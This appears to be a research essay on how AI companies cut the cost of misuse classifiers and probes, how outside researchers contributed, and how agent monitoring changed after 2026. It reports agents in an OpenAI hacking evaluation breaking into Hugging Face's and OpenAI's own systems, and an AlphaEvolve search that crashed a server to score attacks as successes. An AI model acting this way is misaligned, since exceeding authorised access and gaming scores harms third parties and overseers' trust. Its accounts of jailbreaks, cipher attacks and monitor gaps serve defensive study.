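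Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) provides a check on the forecasts, although its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. By then Google DeepMind had a team on loss of control, and Anthropic had a control team and had published SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks that test whether agents can commit sabotage without a monitor noticing. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index's reviewers credited companies with monitoring their models' written reasoning and planning for loss of control, but judged these efforts inadequate.

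The forecast for control was therefore right, but the incentives don't explain it very well. Delaney and colleagues knew of no existing or planned regulation relevant to control, and thought companies might dislike the publicity, since the research assumes that their models could turn against them. They expected companies to take up control if outside researchers showed that it was promising. The only paper they knew of explicitly about control came from an outside group, Redwood Research. Redwood's work may well have led companies to take up control sooner, but the companies were also starting to sell agents that could do more damage, and might have taken it up anyway.

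The forecasts for honesty and power-seeking also look accurate. Anthropic published tests of lie-detection methods in 2025, and Google DeepMind wrote about the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors. OpenAI tested training meant to stop models from scheming, and Google DeepMind studied why some models resist being shut down. There is less evidence on unlearning, but Arb Research lists Google and Microsoft Research among the field's funders.

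The forecast for model organisms was too pessimistic. Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic, which pioneered the approach, might continue with it against its incentives. But OpenAI also took up closely related work in 2025. Earlier that year, the outside group Truthful AI had reported that models can become broadly misaligned after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and OpenAI went on to study the same effect. As with control, a company took up a subject after outsiders had, even though it seemed to offer the company little commercial benefit.

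Multi-agent safety has followed the prediction more closely. None of the 14 outputs that Arb Research lists for Google DeepMind is mainly about it, even though the company has had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems.

*AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, by Delaney and Guest, calls on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. Without their funding, outside researchers won't necessarily do so. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They looked for work on risks that arise once people are using a model, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these subjects, although the universities had much less commercial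 reason to avoid them.

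## How AI companies cut the cost of misuse classifiers

The redundancy argument is strongest for misuse classifiers. Anthropic runs its own and pays more for them as traffic grows. Its safety policy allows it to release its most capable models only with adequate safeguards, and it pays outsiders to attack those safeguards, so it would probably hear about a drop in quality. Within a year of announcing its first Constitutional Classifiers, the company had cut the computing they use by more than 95%.

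Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of those classifiers already showed why it wanted a cheaper system. The company had generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Without the classifiers 86% of them worked, and with the classifiers 4.4% did. In return Anthropic accepted the 23.7% overhead and the 0.38-point rise in refusals. That rise amounted to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. Anthropic added that it was working to reduce both the overhead and the refusals, so any outsider who took up the problem would be competing with the people who ran the system.

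In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a redesign that changed the system in three steps. They measured the system's cost, refusals and resistance to attack after each step.

### Reading the question and the answer together

The original system used one classifier to check the user's question and another to check the model's answer without access to the question. Further testing at Anthropic found harmful exchanges in which the question and the answer each looked harmless separately. The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the question first, then repeatedly checks the question and answer together as the model writes. It stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to start over with each new batch of text.

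Anthropic tested each version by offering rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000 to people who could get past it and extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the original pair, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the original pair worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

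The exchange classifier also used 50% more computing. Anthropic had built it from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of its small models, and it read every answer, a job previously done by an even smaller model. A company that cared only about its computing bill would not have made this change. Anthropic improved the classifier first and looked for savings afterwards, as the second premise of the redundancy argument requires.

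### Putting a cheap classifier in front

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on everything is wasteful. The team's next version was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive classifier, which determines whether to block them. The cheap classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms only trigger a second check that users never notice. The team set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted that it would send about 10% of all traffic to the expensive classifier.

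The average cost of checking an exchange is then

cost = *c* + *p* × *C*

where *c* is the cost of the cheap classifier, *C* the cost of the expensive one, and *p* the share of traffic passed on. In Anthropic's cascade *c* was about a third of *C*, so the cost was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of what it would have been with the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little. Even if *p* fell to zero, the cost would only drop from 0.43 to 0.33. Large further savings needed a much cheaper way to screen the traffic.

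The cascade resisted attack about as well as the exchange classifier. Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, taking 33 hours on average, less than for the exchange classifier. Nobody in the reward programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal attacks, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

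### Activation probes

As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to produce its next token. An activation probe reuses these numbers to estimate how harmful the exchange looks. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The company already pays to compute the activations, so the only extra cost is for this multiplication and addition.

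Cunningham and colleagues work out how small that is. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, one multiplication and one addition per activation come to

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8 billion in total. The probe needs roughly 1/21,000 as many.

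Training a probe to work while the model is still writing is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Anthropic's training examples carry one label for the whole exchange. If an answer turns harmful halfway through, its harmless opening carries the label "harmful" too, and ordinary training would make the probe suspicious of openings like it. The team dealt with this by giving each token a weight in training that depends on its current score *z*:

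weight of token *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens

A token with a score of 4 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless, as long as it scores the harmful part highly. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer also gets a heavy weight, so training strongly discourages such errors. The team also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, which stops a single odd word from setting off the probe.

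On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed around 1.4% of the attacks. It missed fewer than the cascade's cheap classifier and nearly matched the expensive one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the expensive classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the expensive classifier. For those exchanges, the decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic throughout December 2025. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop.

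| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

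Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4, a larger model. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the uncertain 0.38% from 2025. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original pair refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The last step made the system eight times cheaper but raised refusals slightly compared with the cascade without a probe.

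Finding only one vulnerability is also weak evidence of better resistance. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the original would still have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. The cost reduction doesn't depend on chance in this way.

### How much of the saving came from new methods

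From the exchange classifier to the final system, the computing cost fell by a factor of 43. Some of that had little to do with safety research. Between the two versions Anthropic had replaced Claude Haiku 3.5 with Haiku 4.5 as the basis of the expensive classifier and made the software around it more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated classifier alone cut the cost by a factor of 3. Dividing the rest between the cascade and the probe gives

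150 ÷ 3 ÷ 1.8 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 3.5

with 3 for the updated classifier, 1.8 for the cascade and 7.9 for the switch to a probe. The split is approximate. The sum for the cascade above would suggest a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.8.

The updated classifier alone would have brought the relative cost to about 50, an overhead of 12%. The new methods cut it by a further factor of 14. No outsider could claim credit for the factor of 3 from the updated classifier, because a company that keeps releasing better small models will get it anyway. The factor of 14 needed ideas, and an outsider could in principle have had them first.

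An outside team would have had little time to help with Anthropic's own models, though. If it had started on the day of the February 2025 announcement and published an equally cheap design nine months later, it would have been two months ahead of Anthropic, which published its own after eleven months. The team also couldn't have built a probe for Claude, because a probe needs the activations of the model it guards, and only Anthropic has Claude's. It could have shown that probes work on a model with public weights, but Anthropic would still have had to train its own probe and test it on its own traffic.

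The company also moved quickly once it had a promising method. Another version of the paper's abstract, presumably an earlier one, describes the two-classifier cascade as the production system and the probes as something the team had only explored.

### Falling prices

Classifiers also become cheaper as the price of running language models falls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to the argument that newer training methods make models permanently costlier to run, and still finds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability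 falls fast.

None of this automatically lowers a safeguard's overhead, meaning its cost as a percentage of the cost of the model it guards. Cheaper chips, for example, cut both costs by the same proportion, so the overhead stays the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes the effect of cheaper hardware by dividing the price trend for models with public weights by the fall in hardware prices. That leaves the reduction in the number of operations needed for a given task. Even this reduction lowers overhead only if small models improve faster than the large ones they guard.

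Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices for the cheapest class of models halve every 1.10 years, while prices for the most capable class show no clear downward trend. Individual prices in the most capable class sometimes fall, however. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than for the previous versions, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

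If a classifier got cheaper at the rate Du found and the cost of the guarded model stayed the same, an overhead of 23.7% would take about five years to fall to 1%. Anthropic's redesign made the same cut in one year. At Epoch AI's slowest rate, a 9-fold fall each year, it would have taken about a year and a half, which makes Anthropic's research look less important. But that rate is for a fixed level of performance on a fixed test. A classifier has to keep up with attackers who adapt to it, so a small model that was good enough last year may not be good enough now. The true rate is probably between the two, and at either one, a company that did no research on classifiers would still have seen its overhead fall.

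### Similar systems at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to check whether text concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a more expensive classifier then judges only the text that does. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which checks for signs of an attack, the first classifier checks only the topic, so it sends every innocent biology question to the second. How much it saves therefore depends on how often users ask about biology.

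Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of serving users. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared it with. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. A standard linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, and an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, missed 88%.

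The linear probe fails because it averages its scores over the whole prompt, so 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 harmless ones make up about one part in 9,000 of the average. One remedy, training the probe on long prompts, worked well but multiplied the training cost by 22, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. DeepMind would have had to pay that cost again for every new design it tried.

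The team looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One of them, MultiMax, runs several small detectors over the prompt and takes the highest score that each one gives to any token:

score = sum over detectors of (highest score on any token)

MultiMax uses each detector's highest score, so harmless text elsewhere in a prompt can't lower the result, but a longer prompt gives each detector more chances to produce one abnormally high score. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of the attacks in long prompts but wrongly flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, the team chose a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

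The researchers compared whole systems by a weighted error rate. Because real attacks are very rare, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The chosen probe's weighted error rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, and 6.2% for the standard linear probe.

They then combined the chosen probe with Flash in a cascade, which used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high and sent the remaining prompts to Flash. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more of the traffic could reduce errors slightly further, and sending it about 8% of prompts also beat either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error are wide, and the team tested only users' prompts, not Gemini's responses. Still, the results informed the probes that Google has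 since put into the public versions of Gemini.

By early 2026, three of the largest AI companies were running a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. They did not all arrive at this idea independently. Kramár and colleagues built on Anthropic's published work, and both efforts drew on earlier research on probes and cascades, some of it by outsiders. But each company had the staff to turn a published idea into a working product, and each did so for its own reasons.

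### Refusals return with stronger models

Computing is now a minor cost for Anthropic's classifiers, but mistaken refusals became a major problem again in June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a model with much greater skill in biology and cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more accurate classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

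At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users much more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that they cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. Refusals can also directly reduce Anthropic's revenue. According to its help pages, Anthropic doesn't charge for some kinds of blocked request, including those its cybersecurity classifiers stop, if the block comes before the model has written anything.

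The company therefore had good reason to reduce them. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's list of permitted and restricted content, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier. By August, the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, but customers cannot check this.

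### Attacks still succeed

Between the original pair and the final system, Anthropic's computing cost fell by a factor of 29 and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities by a factor of 3.7. DeepMind also made larger gains in cost than in security. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. When they used an AI model to write attacks designed to evade a classifier, the chosen probe missed 42% of them, and Flash, which costs far more to run, still missed 21%.

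The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. These jailbreaks are getting harder to find. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours according to the UK government's summary. The institute also found large differences between systems. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, it attributes them mainly to the effort and money each company has put into its defences. If that is right, a company that saves on computing could make its models safer by spending the money on testing, though it is not required to.

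In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to suspend the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do, and that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company had already doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. During the suspension, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

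## What outside researchers contributed to those savings

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each built their own cheap classifier, but some of the ideas came from people outside both companies. The third premise of the redundancy argument is that a company can cut the cost of a safeguard about as soon without outside help. The two companies' January 2026 papers cite the earlier work they drew on, and the publication dates show what each company already had when that work appeared.

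### Designs that Google DeepMind took from outsiders

Kramár and colleagues say where DeepMind got each part of its probe. The basic idea dates from 2016, when Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal trained simple classifiers on the inner layers of neural networks to find out what information each layer held. They were trying to understand the networks, not to make a safeguard cheaper.

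The attention probe came out of a test of a different tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features people can interpret. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported that sparse autoencoders made slightly better classifiers than ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets to test such claims. When both methods read only the last token of each text, the autoencoders did better on 2.2% of the datasets. When the autoencoders could use every token, they did better on 19.6%. The team suspected that ordinary probes would also improve if they could read the whole text, so it built the attention probe. With this probe added to the comparison, the autoencoders did better on 8.7% of the datasets.

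Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and did the work through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The senior author was Neel Nanda, who also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. Engels later joined DeepMind and worked on its probes.

Another part came from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. LASR Labs, which runs an AI safety research programme, funded the four lead authors. The team wanted to detect conversations in which an error could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, and tried several probe designs on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. One design averages the probe's scores over every stretch of 40 tokens and keeps the highest average. It wasn't among their best, probably because judging a conversation's stakes usually requires reading all of it. The design did well at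 DeepMind, where the problem was to detect a few harmful lines hidden in a very long prompt.

DeepMind combined the two ideas. It shortened the stretch to ten tokens and used the attention probe's weights when averaging:

score of a stretch = sum of (weight × token's score) ÷ sum of weights

DeepMind also ran ten sets of weights side by side. Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose had described this extension of the attention probe on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. DeepMind's own main addition was a small neural network that processes the activations first.

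The weighted error rate was 6.2% for a standard linear probe, 3.5% for an attention probe and 2.6% for the combined design. Choosing a better design reduced errors more than 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 training runs typically did. But all these probes cost almost nothing to run, so the outsiders' designs helped make an already cheap method accurate enough to use rather than making DeepMind's probe cheaper.

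### What Anthropic already had

Anthropic had less to learn from outsiders. Its list of alignment research shows that by April 2024 it was using probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that behave well in training and misbehave later. In June 2025 it published *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, which aimed to cut the cost of its classifiers.

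The team trained its classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. A probe that kept a moving average of its scores did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the model's last layer worked better, matching a classifier a quarter of the model's size. When the team put either one in front of its most expensive classifier, the cost of the whole system fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The team warned that nobody had yet attacked these classifiers directly, and that someone would have to before the company could rely on them.

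Anthropic therefore had the main parts of its final system, a probe followed by a stronger classifier, seven months before it published that system. McKenzie and colleagues published similar results in the same month as Anthropic's earlier study, which a version of their paper describes as concurrent. Their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best language model they tried caught 55%, but language models could need about a million times as much extra computing. Some of their cascades matched a language model's accuracy with a half to a third of the computing.

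Anthropic may have taken one idea from outside researchers. McKenzie and colleagues introduced a probe that gives high-scoring tokens more weight when it averages the scores of a whole text. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic called their own training method closely related, though it applies the weights to the probe's errors during training instead. Weighting the errors and averaging over neighbouring tokens each reduced the number of missed attacks, and using both worked best.

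Anthropic also cites Youstra and colleagues (2025), *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, who studied attacks by customers allowed to fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. An attacker can fine-tune the model to understand a code, then ask harmful questions in that code. One such code hides the message in the last word of each line of a poem. OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost none of these messages and the best language-model monitor caught 88.5%, while a probe caught 99.3%. Youstra and colleagues had not tested the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

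This work was arguably not fully independent of Anthropic. The two researchers who began it were in the MATS programme, and their main supervisor was Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. After twelve weeks they continued as Anthropic contractors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, provided the computing at first, and Anthropic later paid for more. Sharma also co-wrote Anthropic's June 2025 study and wrote most of its January 2026 paper.

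In a July 2025 paper, Hua and colleagues worked out how to divide a limited budget among several monitors to catch as much misbehaviour as possible. Anthropic cites the paper but says it used a simpler two-stage system. DeepMind also cites it, and developed its own method for deciding which cases its probe should pass along.

### The order of events

| Date | Researchers | Development |
|---|---|---|
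| 2016 | Alain and Bengio, University of Montreal | Linear probes |
| April 2024 | Anthropic | Probes that detect sleeper agents |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | First Constitutional Classifiers, with 23.7% overhead |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues, MIT and MATS | Attention probe |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Probe and classifier in a cascade, over ten times cheaper in tests |
| June 2025 | McKenzie and colleagues, LASR Labs and universities | New probe designs, also tested in a cascade |
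| July 2025 | Hua and colleagues | Method for combining monitors within a budget |
| August 2025 | Youstra and colleagues, MATS and Anthropic | Probes that detect coded requests |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Final system running alongside Claude on real traffic |
| January 2026 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Papers on their new systems |

### How much time the outside work saved

After June 2025, Anthropic still had to train a probe for its current models, improve it and have people attack it. McKenzie and colleagues could have shortened only the work of improving it. They saved Anthropic a month or two if it took the weighting from them and would otherwise have needed that long to find something as good, and no time if it had already thought of the weighting. An estimate of zero to two months seems reasonable.

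Moving from a cascade without a probe to the final system cut the overhead from about 6.6% to 0.8%. Each month sooner that this happened would therefore have saved about 6% of what Anthropic spends in a month on running the guarded models. If that spending were $1 billion a year, two months would be worth just under $10 million. This is probably far more than a few student researchers cost, but the savings go to Anthropic and improve safety only if the company spends them on more or better safeguards.

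DeepMind probably gained more time, because its chosen probe contains two designs that outsiders published first. The gain was perhaps one to four months, a guess that allows for some trial and error without those designs. Outsiders may not deserve all the credit, though. Nanda helped produce the attention probe, and McKenzie and colleagues thank Arthur Conmy, who later proposed DeepMind's project, for his advice. DeepMind also developed a related design of its own, MultiMax.

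These estimates go back only to 2025. Alain and Bengio's work was nine years old when Anthropic and DeepMind deployed probes, and companies, universities and independent researchers had all been using probes in the meantime. This delay fits the pattern in medical research, where companies benefit from public basic research years later. Probing is a simple enough idea that someone else would surely have had it, but nobody can say when.

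Citations are poor evidence of what outside researchers contributed. Researchers cite papers that changed their plans, but also papers that appeared too late to affect them. Anthropic, for instance, cites Hua and colleagues mainly to explain what it did differently. Ideas also spread without citations, when a mentor talks to a student or a company hires one. Publication dates don't show when a company had an idea, since it may have had it months before publishing anything. Even a perfect record of influence wouldn't show what the company would have done without that influence.

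Outsiders also contributed by attacking the classifiers, which the citations mostly miss. Anthropic's reward programme relied on outside attackers, and Cunningham and colleagues also thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the nonprofit FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. Records of such attacks also let Anthropic compare the probe with classifiers that cost more to run. The June 2025 study had identified this kind of testing as the missing step, so outside attackers may have done more than outside designers to bring the cheap system into use. However, as one would expect of a company that wanted the saving, Anthropic organised and paid for much of this work.

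### How many people a company needs

A company might still depend on outsiders if it had too few people to follow up its own ideas. For a column that Mint carried in March 2026, a Bloomberg writer asked Glass.ai to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm identified 373 people, 119 of them at Anthropic, by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The count was generous in some respects, since it included fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounty programmes. But a search of public profiles will miss some people. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and that the count "materially understates" the number of people who work on it. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said people across the company contributed. xAI did not reply.

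Even by the low count, there are enough people for a project like this one. Anthropic's January 2026 paper has 29 authors, all at the company, and only three are listed as core contributors to the probe. DeepMind's paper has seven authors, who worked with a larger team to put probes into Gemini. A staff shortage is more likely to hold back work that a company considers less urgent than its classifiers.

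The work can still depend heavily on a few people. Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026, a month after the paper came out. But by that November the company was moving more than 100 additional people to safety and security, nearly as many as Glass.ai had found there in March.

### Automated research

AI systems now also do some of this research. DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Kramár and colleagues gave it an attention probe as a starting point and let it try about 2,500 designs. It closed about half the gap in error rate between that probe and the best result they thought possible. Its design had an error rate of 2.5%, statistically tied with 2.6% for the one people had designed. AlphaEvolve also independently arrived at something much like MultiMax.

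The search needed a lot of human supervision. Some apparent progress was luck in training, and the designs improved less on new data than on the data used to score them. When the team used AlphaEvolve to write attacks on a classifier, it found that very long prompts could crash the server, which counted as a success because the scoring treated a missing answer as one. The researchers recommend starting with small runs, checking results the system isn't optimizing, and correcting the scoring before each larger run. They also credit Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other models with the core of the method for deciding which cases the probe passes on. A researcher then checked and revised it.

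Anthropic has automated more of the research process. In April 2026 it reported on agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. The agents worked on one open safety problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and outperformed human researchers.

Faster research shortens the lead an outside team can gain. In the earlier example, an outside team finished a cheaper safeguard in six months and the company would have needed twelve. If automation makes both of them *k* times as fast, the lead is

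(12 − 6) / *k* months.

At *k* = 2 the outside team's lead falls from six months to three. If only the company speeds up, it also finishes in six months and the outside team has no lead. Outsiders can use AI too, but a company can also use models it hasn't released, and it has the activations and traffic that the work needs. Some of the work would take as long as before, though. Anthropic's final system went through more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people, and automating the experiments wouldn't make those people work faster.

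Cost reduction is especially easy to automate. Kramár and colleagues recommend systems like AlphaEvolve for safety problems that researchers can express as one or a few numbers to improve. A classifier's computing bill, false alarms and missed attacks on a fixed dataset are numbers of this kind, but the choice of which safety problem deserves attention is hard to express that way.

Models also seem to be worse at that decision. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. That result dates from August 2026, and newer models may do better.

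### Leaving the cost-cutting to companies

Outsiders could instead look for safety measures that work and leave companies to make them cheaper. A measure that is expensive at first can still become practical. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from almost a quarter to about 1% within a year, so an outside team that had rejected the original idea as too expensive would have made a mistake.

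This division of labour suits both sides. The company has the computing bill, the traffic and the engineers, while outsiders are free to work on dangers that no company has got round to. Youstra and colleagues are a partial example, since they showed that a standard filter could miss nearly every coded request. If a company wasn't going to look into a problem for two years, an outsider who demonstrates it and finds a remedy, even an expensive one, saves much more time than the month or two estimated for Anthropic.

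This plan is hard for many outside groups to carry out, because expensive methods are expensive to study and these groups have little computing power of their own. It also depends on a company wanting a safety measure enough to spend money on making it cheaper. Companies will probably be more interested in a demonstration that a method catches attacks on customers' data than in one that it guards against a remote catastrophe. Outside researchers may have to lower the cost of measures against catastrophe themselves before anyone will try them.

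Some measures can stay expensive if companies use them on very little of their work. Suppose a much safer agent costs 100 times as much to run as an ordinary one. Using it for 0.1% of the work raises the total bill by about 10%, while using it for 1% roughly doubles the bill. A measure that costs only ten times as much is affordable for the riskiest 1% of tasks, since it would add about 9%, but one that costs 100 times as much has to be limited to a smaller share.

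A company could use a very safe but expensive agent only for the tasks where an error would do the most damage, such as developing its next frontier model. It could also arrange the work so that fewer steps are dangerous. Most employees of a business can't draw on its bank account themselves and have to send a request to someone who can. Similarly, ordinary agents could prepare changes to the code that trains a model, and only the expensive agent could approve them. The company could also use the expensive agent's judgments to train cheaper agents. If arrangements like these work, outside research on very safe but costly systems could be useful long before anyone makes those systems cheap.

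Picking out the dangerous 1% is harder when someone is trying to hide it. An attacker will make a harmful request look like ordinary traffic, so a misuse safeguard has to screen everything. A cascade is a compromise in which a first check screens all traffic and a second examines only what the first passes on. Anthropic's probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so a second check that used as much computing as the guarded model would add only about 5.5% to the computing the model already uses. But as the June 2025 study pointed out, an attack that gets past the first check never reaches the second.

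## Monitoring AI agents for misbehaviour before and after July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AI companies had less commercial reason to monitor their own agents than to block misuse by customers. A published jailbreak embarrasses a company immediately, but outsiders were unlikely to hear about an agent that misbehaved during an internal test. That changed within weeks, after agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI now monitors far more of its agents' work, which costs enough that the company should want to reduce the expense.

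### What OpenAI monitored and what it left out

OpenAI's main monitoring method is to read a model's chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the method a new and fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and outside researchers from METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

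By July 2026, OpenAI was monitoring many of its largest reinforcement learning runs, which train models by trial and error, and a significant majority of its employees' use of coding agents. It started with the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. But it acknowledged in August that it had not monitored all the training and other work in which models used tools.

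The gaps included some capability evaluations. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI tested their hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its released models have. As a result, agents instructed to hack had less supervision than agents fixing ordinary code.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking one of these tests, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal one that the company never meant to release. Its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI began to investigate only on July 19, after a security alert about its own infrastructure, and linked this to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

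OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were off during the test. When OpenAI later ran them on records of the incident, it concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been at least nine days before the actual warning. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

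Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the warning. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was. The instructions and software around a model can also provide cheap protection. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with those used in the public ChatGPT.

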